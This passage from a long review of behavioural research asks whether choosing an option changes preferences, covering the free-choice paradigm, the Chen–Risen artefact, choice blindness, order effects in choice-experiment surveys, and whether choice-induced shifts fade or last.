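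It would be surprising if choosing a film once raised its value by a quarter of the scale. The model uses a person's original rating as each item's starting value. If she liked a film more than her rating suggested, she would tend to choose it every time it appeared, and this could wrongly show up in the model as an effect of her first choice. Heckman described the same problem in women's employment, and it also affects experiments on whether choosing an option makes people like it more. The researchers balanced the position of the best item within each sequence, which supports their conclusion about hidden comparisons, but they did not randomly assign which items people had chosen before.

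*The attribute carryover effect* reports three experiments in which people made a choice in phases, identifying a favourite and a runner-up. When the favourite was then unavailable, people with weak preferences about the attributes often rejected their runner-up for something that shared a desirable attribute with the favourite, even if it had not met their original criteria. Earlier steps in a choice can therefore change what people look for in the next one, at least when their initial preferences are weak.

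Spicer and colleagues found that question order made no difference to how consistently people chose between gambles, which is some evidence against an advantage for early favourites. But it is a weak test of whether a favourite that keeps coming back has an advantage, because people could see the amounts and odds, and no early favourite returned from one question to the next.

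## Whether choosing an option makes people like it more

A favourite could also keep its lead because people come to like whatever they choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm tested this idea in 1956. People rated several products, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated all the products again. On average, the chosen product rose and the rejected one fell. Researchers call this procedure the free-choice paradigm and measure the result as the spread:

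spread = (change in the chosen item's rating) − (change in the rejected item's rating)

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance offers one explanation. If the woman looking for a flat chooses A, she has to pay more rent than she would for C. Knowing this conflicts with her choice and makes her uncomfortable, so she persuades herself that A is better than she had thought and C is worse. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, she works out what she likes partly by observing what she does, much as a stranger would. She can therefore infer from her choice that she must prefer A, without feeling any discomfort. On either account, answering a pairwise question changes the preference that the researcher was trying to measure.

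### The Chen–Risen artefact

For half a century, psychologists took a positive spread as evidence that choices change preferences. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that one can appear even when preferences don't change.

Suppose the woman rates flats A and C at 5 out of 10. Her true values are 6 for A and 4 for C, but she made an error of one point on each. She then picks A because she likes it more. Her errors average zero, so when she rates the flats again, she will typically give A a 6 and C a 4. A has risen by one point and C has fallen by one, so the spread is 2, even though she likes both flats as much as she did at the start.

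She might also pick C by mistake, which would give a spread of −2. If one point on the rating scale equals one unit in the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 means she picks A 88% of the time. Her average spread is then (0.88 × 2) − (0.12 × 2), or about 1.5. It would be zero only if she chose at random, because her choice would then be unrelated to what she likes.

The argument needs three assumptions: ratings are right on average, they contain some error, and choices at least partly follow preferences. Chen and Risen offered a proof that the spread must be positive under these assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, refuted the proof with a model that meets all three assumptions but can produce a negative spread. The claim does hold when the two first ratings are identical, as in the example above. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree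 that the paradigm is flawed but think decades of consistently positive results still point to a real effect.

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) simulated people with fixed preferences and found a clear spread after choices between items with equal ratings, but hardly any after easy choices between a liked item and a disliked one. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, since an easy choice causes little discomfort, so finding it in real data doesn't support the theory over the artefact. The artefact could also explain why people with amnesia showed a spread in an earlier experiment, since fixed preferences would produce one whether or not people remembered their choices.

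A control group doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Brehm and many later researchers compared people who chose between two items with people who rated the items twice but never chose between them. They left out anyone who had chosen the lower-rated item, typically about a quarter of those who chose. These were the people most likely to reverse their ratings the second time, and similar people remained in the control group, so the two groups would differ even if choosing had no effect.

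The same mistake can occur with pairwise questions alone. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom found three items that a child liked equally, such as stickers, and let the child choose between two of them. They then had the child choose between the rejected item and the third. Children picked the rejected item only 37% of the time. When the experimenter had instead given them one of the first two items, they picked the other one over the third 53% of the time. This looks as though rejecting an item made children like it less.

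But Chen and Risen point out that there are six ways to rank stickers A, B and C, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of three rankings: A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. C is ahead of B in two of these. If all six rankings were equally common at the start and children made no errors, the children who picked A over B would pick B over C a third of the time, even if their preferences hadn't changed. An option that was just rejected is therefore likely to be rejected again, even when the alternative is new.

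### Moving the choice after both ratings

Chen and Risen devised a control group whose choices reveal the same information about preferences but can't affect the rankings. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, then ranked all 15 again. The other half made this choice only after the second ranking. Any spread in the second group must come from the artefact, because those students finished ranking before they chose.

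The students in this experiment made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they chose. Chen and Risen thought this might have been too little to cause dissonance, so they ran a second experiment with 100 students who knew they would get the print they picked. The table shows the average spread, measured in places on the ranking.

| Experiment | Choice between the rankings | Choice after both rankings |
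|---|---|---|
| One of 12 chosen prints as a prize | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Chosen print guaranteed | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In both experiments, the prints' rankings moved apart before anyone had chosen between them. The difference between the groups in the first experiment was small enough to be due to chance. The one-place difference in the second was close to statistical significance (p = 0.06), so choosing may have had a real effect in addition to the artefact.

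The traditional analysis would have made the effect of choosing look much more certain. In the first experiment, the 28 students who chose their seventh-ranked print before re-ranking moved it 1.36 places further ahead of the ninth-ranked print. Across all 40 students in the control group, the two prints moved about 0.1 places closer together. The difference between these groups is statistically significant, and Chen and Risen say researchers would have mistaken it for the effect of choosing.

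### Choices that reveal nothing

Another solution is to make the choice independent of what people like. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Sharot (2010) in which people rated holiday destinations and then chose between pairs of them that supposedly flashed on a screen too quickly to see. The screen had shown only meaningless strings of letters, so people were guessing. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to destinations that a computer had picked for them. The result is weak evidence on its own because it was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction.

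In 2012, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues had people make real choices, but arranged which items they would probably choose. They took two items with the same rating and paired one with a better item, so that it would probably be rejected, and the other with a worse item, so that it would probably be chosen. Izuma and Murayama warn that excluding people who chose unexpectedly brings back part of the artefact. When Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues included everyone and grouped the items by the pairs they had assigned, ratings of the items likely to be chosen still rose relative to those likely to be rejected.

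*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using versions of the paradigm designed to avoid the artefact. The estimated effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages this far apart, a random person from the higher group will outscore a random person from the lower one about 61% of the time.

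Enisman and colleagues found no evidence that publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and ignore the rest, could explain the effect. Izuma and Murayama had reached a smaller estimate of 0.26, but from only four corrected studies. A meta-analysis of traditional studies gave 0.61. Enisman and colleagues' larger set of studies is better evidence that choosing changes how people rate things. But the average depends on how well each study removed the artefact, and people whose ratings change won't necessarily choose differently.

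*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested later choices directly in a large online experiment with real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was randomly assigned to be obviously better or obviously worse. This let the experimenters predict, without deceiving anyone, whether the participant would choose or reject the target. Each participant then chose between the target and a new lottery that was better in some ways and worse in others.

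If choosing an option makes people like it more, those who first chose the target should have picked it more often the second time than those who first rejected it. The two groups picked it almost exactly as often. Alós-Ferrer and Granic registered their plan in advance and recruited enough people to detect an effect of the size they were looking for, so this result is strong evidence against a sizeable effect in choices of this kind.

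The result may not apply to harder first choices. Someone who picks an obviously better lottery gives up nothing she wants, so she has little dissonance to reduce, and she learns only that she likes money. Choosing a short journey over a low rent means giving something up, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that their experiment doesn't show how such trade-offs affect later choices. The lotteries also had exact prizes and probabilities, whereas people asked about holidays or paintings have more room to reconsider what they think.

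### Choosing one face and receiving the other

A research group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to change what people believed they had chosen after a real comparison, rather than a guess between two hidden holiday destinations. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other one, and asked for the reasons for the choice. People usually failed to notice the switch and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

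Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether the false choice influenced later ones. They asked 40 people to choose between the faces in 15 pairs, and swapped the photographs for three pairs per person. Participants noticed at most a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed strange. After explaining each choice, participants rated both faces. They then chose again from every pair, without any swaps.

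| What happened after the first choice | Picked the same face the second time |
|---|---|
| Received the face they chose | 93.3% |
| Received the other face | 56.6% |
| Received the other face and noticed | 82.5% |
| Received the other face and didn't notice | 43.8% |

People who didn't notice a swap therefore picked the face they had originally rejected 56% of the time. This group may include many people who had only a slight preference, since a swap is easier to miss when two faces seem equally attractive. Comparing the first two rows is fairer, because the researchers decided which pairs to swap, and it still shows a drop of nearly 37 percentage points.

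At the end, people rated the faces one at a time in random order. They gave higher ratings to rejected faces they had received in a swap than to other rejected faces. Their ratings of the faces they had originally chosen were not significantly lower after a swap. In the blind holiday choices, too, ratings rose for the option people thought they had chosen but did not fall for the other.

Looking at a face for longer may have made people like it more, but this doesn't seem to account for the whole effect. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues gave 20 people either the chosen or the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds, without hiding which it was. People chose consistently 88% of the time after looking at the face they had chosen and 78% after looking at the one they had rejected, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 20 people went through the card trick without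 rating the faces, and they chose consistently only 62% of the time after a swap.

These experiments show that a false belief about an earlier answer can change a later one, but not that the belief alone is enough. People also had to explain the supposed choice, and thinking up reasons to like a face might have made them like it. Some may also have repeated what they thought was their earlier answer to seem consistent. The separate ratings make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but people gave them in the same session as their choices.

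Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception over dissonance as the explanation. In related work, people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that those who missed it felt no conflict to resolve. The researchers also describe how the same thing could happen without a trick. Someone who prefers A might pick B by accident, take this as a sign that she likes B, and start to prefer it. In an ordinary survey, a random error in one answer could then shift the person's preferences.

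### Tracking values through a series of snack choices

The experiments described so far included one or two choices about each item. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment with seven choices about each item. Thirty people first said how much they would pay, from nothing to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then each made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, with 60 pairs appearing twice. People picked the snack they had valued more highly only 64% of the time.

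The researchers wrote an algorithm called Reval, which starts with the prices a person stated. After each choice, it raises the value of the chosen snack by δ and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The δ that best explained each person's choices averaged 18 cents. Suppose someone values pretzels and raisins at $1.00 each and then chooses the pretzels. With a δ of 18 cents, Reval now values the pretzels at $1.18 and the raisins at 82 cents. If the person next chooses between the pretzels and a chocolate bar they priced at $1.20, Reval predicts an almost even choice, whereas the stated prices favour the chocolate.

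The updated values predicted choices better than the stated prices did. They also predicted how long people would take to choose, although Reval had not used response times. People decide more slowly when they like two snacks about equally, and the updated values better identified these difficult choices. The updated values also correlated more closely with activity in a region at the front of the brain that responds to how much people value things.

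Reval might have done better only because it corrected errors in the stated prices, the same problem that affects Hu and colleagues' estimate of the bonus for a chosen item. In the first of several checks, Zylberberg and colleagues simulated people whose choices depended on the stated prices plus noise. The best δ for these people was close to zero, so the algorithm doesn't find changes in every noisy set of choices. But this check assumes that the stated prices were correct, which Chen and Risen would dispute.

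Two other checks don't need that assumption. When the same pair appeared twice, people were more likely to choose the same snack if fewer trials came between, a sign of drift that Spicer and colleagues also found with gambles. The second check was to run Reval backwards, from a person's last choice to the first. If the person's values were fixed but differed from their stated prices, the algorithm should do equally well in either direction. It did better in the correct order, which suggests that values changed during the session.

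The advantage of the correct order also appeared in a second set of snack choices, but not in a third, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. In the main experiment, Reval outperformed the stated prices even when it was run backwards. Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge that errors in those prices may have contributed to its success, so the 18 cents may reflect those errors as well as the effect of one choice on a snack's value.

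These checks also don't show that choosing caused the changes. A person might gradually start to want something salty, choose pretzels several times, and then lose interest. The researchers built a model in which each snack's value changes at random while a person is thinking about it, then continues from the same point when the snack returns. Choosing a snack doesn't raise its value in this model, yet the simulated choices produced a positive δ and favoured the correct order, as the real ones had. The model resembles the version of Heckman's urn whose contents change at random.

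The pairs appeared in random order, but the researchers did not assign groups to different orders and compare them. The study is therefore good evidence of drift but only indirect evidence that order causes it. Because the order was random, a stronger test could compare equally popular snacks that were paired with their weakest rivals at different times. If winning raises a snack's value, those paired with weak rivals early should do better in the middle of the session than those paired with them late.

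### When every answer is also a choice

In a series of pairwise questions, each answer could slightly change the values that determine the next one. Suppose the woman likes flats A and B equally, and each choice raises the chosen option by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale and lowers the rejected one by 0.2. Whichever flat she happens to pick first then leads by 0.4, so she has a 60% chance of picking it again. A researcher might conclude that she had a weak preference from the start. Across many such people, about half would come to favour each flat, so the group as a whole would show no change.

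The order of the questions affects a group only if it gives one option more wins than the other before they meet. In the three-question experiment described earlier, A and B each beat the weak flat, W, before people compare them. Their bonuses are equal, so the order of those two questions makes no difference unless bonuses fade. An experiment could find no effect of order there even if every choice changed people's preferences. Putting the A–B question second would be a better test:

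| Group | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-first | A–W | A–B | B–W |
| B-first | B–W | A–B | A–W |

If W always loses, A leads by 0.2 when the first group compares it with B, and 55% will pick A. In the second group, B leads by 0.2, and 45% will pick A. After the third question, both flats have beaten W once, so those bonuses cancel out, leaving only the 0.4 lead of whichever flat each person picked in the A–B question. If everyone then compares A with B again, 51% of the first group and 49% of the second will pick A. The difference between the groups has shrunk from ten points to two even though no bonus has faded. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 10,000 people per group.

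A larger effect would be easier to detect. If each choice moved the values by 1 instead of 0.2, 73% of the first group and 27% of the second would pick A at first, and 68% and 32% at the end. The lottery experiment suggests the effect can be close to zero when people know exactly what they are choosing between and one option is plainly better. The experiment with swapped faces suggests it can be large when people judge by impression, although those people also had to defend their supposed choice. The effect in most pairwise surveys is probably in between, because they contain real trade-offs but don't usually ask people to justify every answer or deceive them about what they chose.

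## Whether different question orders lead to the same preferences in long surveys

Economists often value things that have no market price, such as better tap water, by asking people long series of questions about real trade-offs. In a choice experiment, they describe each option by a few features, usually including its cost, and vary these features from one question to the next. Choice experiments are the most common way to measure preferences about health care, according to *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025).

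An invented question shows how it works. A woman's tap water smells of chlorine on five days a month. Would she rather leave it as it is, or cut this to two days and pay £20 more a year? Other questions offer different numbers of days at different prices. The economist then fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the value of an option is the sum of the values of its features:

P(accepts) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(a × days avoided − b × price)))

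Here a is the weight people give to each day without the smell, b is the weight they give to each pound, and λ is higher when they make fewer errors. The answers determine only the products λa and λb, but dividing λa by λb cancels λ and leaves a/b, the amount people would pay to avoid one day of the smell. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.03, they would pay £10 to avoid one day and £30 to avoid three.

Fewer errors and a change in preference therefore look different in the data. The table shows how many people would accept the offer of three days at each price.

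| Price per year | First answers | Later answers, with λ doubled | Later answers, with a day worth £12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 57% | 65% | 62% |
| £30 | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| £40 | 43% | 35% | 47% |

When people's errors shrink, they react more sharply to the price but still split evenly at £30. When they come to value a day at £12, they split evenly at £36. The simplest form of preference discovery predicts smaller errors but not a change in how much people value a day.

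### How answers change during a series

In 2012, the economists Fredrik Carlsson, Morten Raun Mørkbak and Søren Bøye Olsen reported both kinds of change in a survey about chicken breast fillets. People answered 16 questions, and the last eight were identical to the first eight. Errors were smaller the second time, which the researchers attributed mainly to the very first question. The amount people would pay also rose significantly for two of the fillets' four attributes. Smaller errors can't explain this rise, because λ cancels out of that amount. People probably hadn't stopped paying attention to the price either, since that would tend to raise the amounts for all four attributes.

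Preferences, or at least the trade-offs people made, had therefore shifted by the second half. But the comparison is between two halves of one series, not between groups given different orders, so everyone might have ended up with the same preferences whichever question came first.

If the first answer is unusually unreliable, researchers could begin with a practice question and ignore the answer. But the price and other features in that question might influence every later answer, which is why a water quality survey described in *Learning how to choose* gave separate groups different practice questions. If everyone saw the same practice question, any bias it caused would remain even in a large sample, whereas random errors in the first answer tend to average out.

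*Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day, Bateman and colleagues, 2012) reports a large experiment on improvements to tap water, which tested for two kinds of order effect. A position effect depends on how far into the series a question comes, so tiredness could cause one. A precedent effect depends on what the earlier questions offered. A charge of £20 may look cheap to someone who has just considered £40 and expensive to someone who has just considered £5, even if both are answering their fifth question.

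Day and colleagues tested for order effects in both people's preferences and the randomness of their answers, and found robust evidence of them. Letting some people see the choices in advance significantly changed how order affected their preferences. One possible reason is that people who don't know what is coming may turn down a fair offer in the hope of a better one, or regret an early yes when a cheaper offer appears. Those who have seen the whole list have less reason to do either. Order still affected their preferences, though, so not knowing what is coming can't be the whole explanation.

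Precedent effects are more relevant here than position effects, because shuffling the questions changes what comes before each one. *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments* reports that the order of the questions matters, not only each question's position. The prices and goods offered earlier both affected later answers, and these effects compounded over the series. This is direct evidence that the influence of order doesn't always fade as people answer more questions.

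Order effects can begin before the first choice. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* describes an online climate change survey in which researchers found order effects from attitude questions asked before the questions about paying for climate policies. Randomising only the order of the choices would not remove such an effect.

### Order effects that fit fixed preferences

The order of questions can change a person's answers even when her preferences are fixed, if she thinks she would have to pay every amount she offers. Once she has agreed to pay £30 a year for better water, she has £30 less for cleaner air, so she may sensibly offer less for the air than if that question had come first. In a Norwegian survey about halving air pollution from cars, the amount people said they would pay depended considerably on where the question came among several others. Yet the researchers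 could not reject the hypothesis that the answers were consistent with each other, and argued that the order effects might reflect rational choice.

A survey can reduce this problem by telling people to treat each offer separately. Stewart (2002) describes a study in which two groups valued three health care programmes in opposite orders. The interviewers explained that the programmes were competing for funding, but asked people to ignore the other two when valuing each one. Standard theory then gives no reason for the order to matter. One programme came second in both orders but followed a different programme in each, so for that programme the design also separates the effect of the preceding programme from the effect of position.

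People might not follow such instructions, and a woman who has said yes to five charges may feel poorer even though she hasn't paid any of them. Pairwise questions without prices largely avoid this problem, because choosing flat A over flat B doesn't leave her with less to spend when she compares A with C.

### Whether the influence of a starting price fades

In some surveys, interviewers ask each person twice about paying for the same improvement. If a woman agrees to pay £20, the interviewer asks about £40, and if she refuses, the interviewer asks about £10. The second answer narrows down what the improvement is worth to her, but the first price may also change that value. Suppose the improvement is worth £30 to her before the interview, and her value then moves a quarter of the way towards the first price. Starting at £10 would lower her value to £25, and starting at £50 would raise it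 to £35.

Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, used repeated questions of this type to test whether people have a well-formed value from the start, discover one through repetition and experience, or build consistent answers around an arbitrary first number. Bateman and colleagues rejected the first and third views. As in their 2006 paper, which appears to describe the same experiment, answers moved closer to standard theory with repetition. The usual findings of bias and anchoring with this type of question did not hold. In terms of the table above, the estimates shifted towards each other.

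This is the best evidence here that people who start from different questions can end up with the same preferences. But a value's agreement with standard theory is only weak evidence that people held it before they were asked. Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues, in *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV) using advanced information*, distinguish consistent values that people discover from consistent values that the preceding prices have shaped, and both kinds can agree with standard theory.

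### The shaping hypothesis

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, proposed the shaping hypothesis as an alternative to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. When people trade repeatedly, their behaviour often moves closer to what standard theory predicts. Under the shaping hypothesis, this happens because they adjust their preferences to the prices they see.

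Suppose a woman would sell a mug for £6, and after each round of trading her asking price moves a third of the way towards the market price. If the market price is always £8, she will ask £7.41 after three rounds. If it is always £4, she will ask £4.59. In both markets her asking price changes less each round, so her answers look increasingly settled. But the two final prices are £2.82 apart, even though she started at £6 in both markets. A researcher who saw only one market could easily conclude that the woman had discovered what the mug was worth to her.

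Loomes and his colleagues designed a market experiment to separate the two hypotheses, using the gap between what people demand for something they own and what they would pay to get it. A shrinking gap is not enough to decide between them, because experience could be removing errors on both sides, or buyers and sellers could be moving towards the same visible price. A more useful test is whether people's bids follow the price when the price differs.

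*Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2009) reports a later market experiment in which the gap between buying and selling valuations shrank with repetition, but preference reversals persisted. If repetition revealed orderly underlying preferences, both the gap and the reversals should have faded.

*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* reports that a limited amount of experience in repeated auctions eliminated the usual preference reversal, but further experience produced the opposite one. A researcher who stopped the experiment after the usual reversal disappeared and before the opposite one emerged would have concluded that people had discovered their preferences. The two experiments gave little support to the claim that bids move towards past prices, but strong support to another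 mechanism, in which people bid less after a bad result.

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, found clearer evidence that markets shape preferences. Manipulating the prices people expected and giving them feedback from markets whose prices had diverged both influenced how much they valued the goods. The study separated this influence from market discipline, in which bad trades encourage people to correct their behaviour. The distinction matters because people can learn something useful from prices, but prices can also shift their valuations.

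Together with Tufano's auctions, which also favoured shaping, these results make it hard to accept growing consistency as proof that people are discovering their preferences. But they don't establish that people always follow the last price they saw. Survey respondents also have less reason than traders to correct themselves, because they make no bad trades to learn from.

### Which experience makes preferences stable

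Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied what kind of practice makes people's preferences stable. They used unpleasant noises because they needed a subject that was new to everyone. They paid 84 students, partly in points, to listen to sounds that differed in loudness and length.

The students first had one of four kinds of experience. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and a second also heard them. A third made easy choices, such as between 0.15 and 0.13 points for the same noise. A fourth made hard choices, such as between 0.15 points for six seconds and 0.40 points for six seconds of something louder. Everyone then compared ten new sounds in all 45 possible pairs, listening to the chosen sound each time. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten sounds according to preference.

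The researchers counted how often a student's choices contradicted the final ratings. Among students who had begun by hearing the sounds without choosing, contradictions fell from 35% of the first nine comparisons to 21% of the last nine. Contradictions fell significantly in every group except the one that had begun with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely took this to mean that hard choices had already settled those students' preferences. Their evidence is thin, because the groups did not differ significantly in total contradictions.

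The falling numbers could also mean that the students' preferences drifted throughout the session. The students gave their final ratings straight after the last comparisons, so drift would have made their late choices match the ratings better than their early ones, even if their error rate hadn't changed. The measure therefore can't distinguish between students discovering their preferences and the comparisons shaping them. It also compares each student's choices only with that student's own ratings, so it doesn't show whether students in different groups came to like the same sounds.

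Students' confidence was a poor guide to how consistent their choices were. Those who had begun with easy choices were surer of their later answers than those who had begun with hard ones, and Hoeffler and Ariely found that these differences in confidence were hard to change. The easy choices may have made the whole task look simple. In Dutta's model, easy comparisons can help with a hard one, but only when a person can learn something about the hard one from them. For example, someone who chooses more points over fewer at the same noise level learns nothing about how much noise she would accept to gain a point.

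In another of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens. Their choices contradicted their final ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two thirds of the time, so the students had become more consistent, but their preferences were still far from settled. As they went on, they also chose faster and felt surer of how much each feature mattered.

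A single choice had a less certain effect. In a study of 182 students, those who chose between two products gave slightly narrower ranges for the importance of each feature than those who just read about them, but the difference was only marginally significant. The students were judging what mattered to the average student, so the result is indirect evidence about their own preferences.

### Preferences learned among particular options

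Even a preference that has settled in one set of questions may not help people choose in another. Amir and Levav (2008) argued that this can happen when people learn to choose with the help of a decoy. Suppose laptop A has more memory, laptop B is faster, and a third laptop has as much memory as A but is slower than both. Nobody should want the third, but it makes A look good by comparison. Amir and Levav argued that people who repeatedly choose A learn to look for the option that obviously beats another, rather than learning how much they value memory. Without the decoy, they are still unsure what they want and may choose a compromise between the extremes.

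Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, found that earlier questions did affect later choices. They had 100 students choose among products in six categories, either with or without decoys, and then choose again with a middle option added. Students who had seen decoys picked the middle option 31% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. The statistical test treated each student's six answers as if they came from six people, so it overstates the certainty of this result.

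In a second experiment, 181 students made six choices between laptops, spent about five minutes on a word puzzle, and then chose from a new set of three. Overall, almost the same share picked the middle laptop with decoys (44%) as without (45%). A difference appeared only when Shen and Liu compared students who had picked the A laptops equally often. That comparison is hard to interpret because a student who picked them five times without decoys probably valued memory more than one who needed decoys to do so.

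Because people were randomly assigned, the groups' final choices can be compared directly. Among those who had seen decoys, 18% picked the laptop with the most memory, compared with 6% of those who hadn't, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The earlier questions apparently gave people a preference that lasted at least a few minutes after the setting changed. However, the groups had seen different questions, and changing only the order of the questions would usually be a smaller intervention.

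### When different orders should converge

The effect of starting prices faded with repetition while precedent effects built up, but these findings may be compatible. A starting price appears only once, and each later question dilutes its effect while also giving people a new offer to compare with the next. If this explanation is right, two groups' answers should move closer together when they have recently seen similar questions, and may stay apart when one group has been looking at bargains and the other at bad deals.

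Different orders are also more likely to lead to the same preferences when they soon expose people to the same trade-offs. This is less likely when the questions are sorted, for example with all the cheap options before any of the expensive ones. Randomising the order separately for each person prevents one sequence from biasing everyone in the same direction, but the order each person gets can still affect their answers.

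Even if every question order led to the same preferences, that would not show where the preferences came from. Suppose each person's valuation moves towards the average price in the questions. People would then end up with similar valuations whatever order they saw, but those valuations would be higher in a survey with prices from £20 to £200 than in one with prices from £5 to £50. To detect this, a researcher has to vary the set of questions as well as their order. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) makes the related point that stable preferences are compatible with theories of preference construction.

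## What remains of a preference after a delay

The decoys in Shen and Liu's second experiment still affected choices about five minutes later. People who collect such answers usually rely on them for much longer, so it matters whether these effects last for days or years. Shen and Liu describe earlier findings as contradictory, because the effects of a choice faded quickly in one set of experiments and lasted for years in another.

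### Ratings that returned to where they started

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) again used the choice between jobs at Splendor and Bonnie's Best. In their first experiment, 28 students rated features such as a private office or a long commute before they saw the offers, just after choosing, and a week later. Before the last rating, they were told that both companies had moved away, so the decision was closed. In the second experiment, 82 students also chose between jobs at two other companies, Grand Value and Zacks. They gave their last ratings ten minutes after the second choice and within about 15 minutes of the first.

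The table shows how strongly the students' ratings favoured the job they chose. They rated each feature from −5 to +5, and a score of zero would mean the ratings favoured neither job.

| Choice | Before | Just after | After the delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splendor or Bonnie's Best (28 students) | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 | One week |
| Splendor or Bonnie's Best (82 students) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 | About 15 minutes |
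| Grand Value or Zacks (same 82 students) | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 | 10 minutes |

The shift had disappeared after a week. About three quarters of the shift for Grand Value and Zacks had disappeared after ten minutes, but about 90% of the average shift for the other pair remained after 15 minutes. Simon and colleagues emphasise that when they split the students by the job they had chosen, three of the four groups had returned to their starting level. The exception was the largest group, the 63% who chose Bonnie's Best, and the researchers have no clear explanation for it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these shifts fade within a week than that they fade within minutes.

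The wording of the questions also changed. Before the choice and after the delay, students rated working in a cubicle in general. Just after choosing, they rated the cubicle at Bonnie's Best, and some may have minded it less because they were thinking of that company's higher salary. Their ratings could then have fallen back because the question returned to its original wording. Simon and colleagues doubt this, since the ratings of all the features moved in the predicted direction. The change in wording also can't explain why students who chose Bonnie's Best still favoured it after 15 minutes, when the questions were again about features in general.

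The students in the first experiment also rated how much each kind of feature mattered, from 0 to 8. Before choosing, they gave an average of 5.7 both to the features on which their chosen job was better and to those on which it was worse. Just after choosing, the averages were 5.9 and 4.6, and a week later they were 5.2 and 4.8, so the gap had shrunk from 1.3 points to 0.4. With only 28 students, the remaining gap could be due to chance or to a small lasting change.

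Neither experiment included people who rated the features without making a choice. This would matter more if Simon and colleagues claimed that the change lasts. The Chen–Risen artefact doesn't fade, because people have no reason to repeat the errors in their first ratings a week later. It therefore can't explain a shift that appears and then disappears.

*The Elasticity of Preferences* reports similar results over a longer period. People chose between the same options twice, six to eight weeks apart. Before the second choice, their preferences for the features had returned to near their original levels. When they chose again, their preferences shifted to support whichever option they chose the second time. The same thing happened when the researchers made one option more attractive. If the first choice had permanently changed how much people cared about each feature, their preferences should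 still have been different when they began the second.

### Holiday ratings that stayed higher for years

Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, found an effect of choice on preference that did last. They asked 39 students to rate from 1 to 6 how happy they would be to spend a holiday in each of 80 places. Nineteen students then made imaginary choices between pairs of places, most of which they had rated equally. For the other 20, a computer chose at random, and the students pressed a button to show which place it had picked. Everyone rated the places again a few minutes later. Eighteen of them, nine from each group, did so again two and a half to three years later.

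Students who had made their own choices gave higher ratings to places they had picked over equally rated ones, both within minutes and about three years later. Their ratings of the rejected places did not fall significantly. The computer's choices had no significant effect on ratings.

The Chen–Risen artefact is a threat here because the rise lasted. Sharot and colleagues therefore asked the students in the computer group to make their own choices between the same places, about six months after their final ratings. When they sorted the earlier ratings by these late choices, the ratings of the places students later picked had already risen within minutes of the computer's choices. This rise must have come from the artefact, but it was smaller than the rise among students who had chosen for themselves.

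That comparison used the ratings from the first day. For the later ratings, Sharot and colleagues rely on an analysis of both sets of ratings together, which found no sign that the effect had changed. With nine people left in each group, that analysis could easily have missed a large change.

If the students' tastes drifted over three years, their late choices are weaker evidence of what they had liked at the start. The control group may therefore understate the artefact in the first-day ratings. This is less of a problem for the final ratings, because the same students made their choices only six months later.

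The results suggest that choosing something can make people like it more for years, but nine people are too few to show how large or common the effect is. Sharot and colleagues add that choosing a holiday did not lead people to experience it. They cite Vroom and Deci's 1971 follow-up of business school graduates, which found that the graduates stopped overvaluing the job they chose once they had experienced it, but continued to undervalue the jobs they had rejected.

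### Whether the two results conflict

Both results could be right, because Simon and colleagues asked about features while Sharot and colleagues asked about the options themselves. Suppose the woman chooses flat A for its short journey. For the next hour, she may care more about short journeys in general. A week later, that effect may be gone, but she may still like flat A more than she did before the choice because she remembers choosing it.

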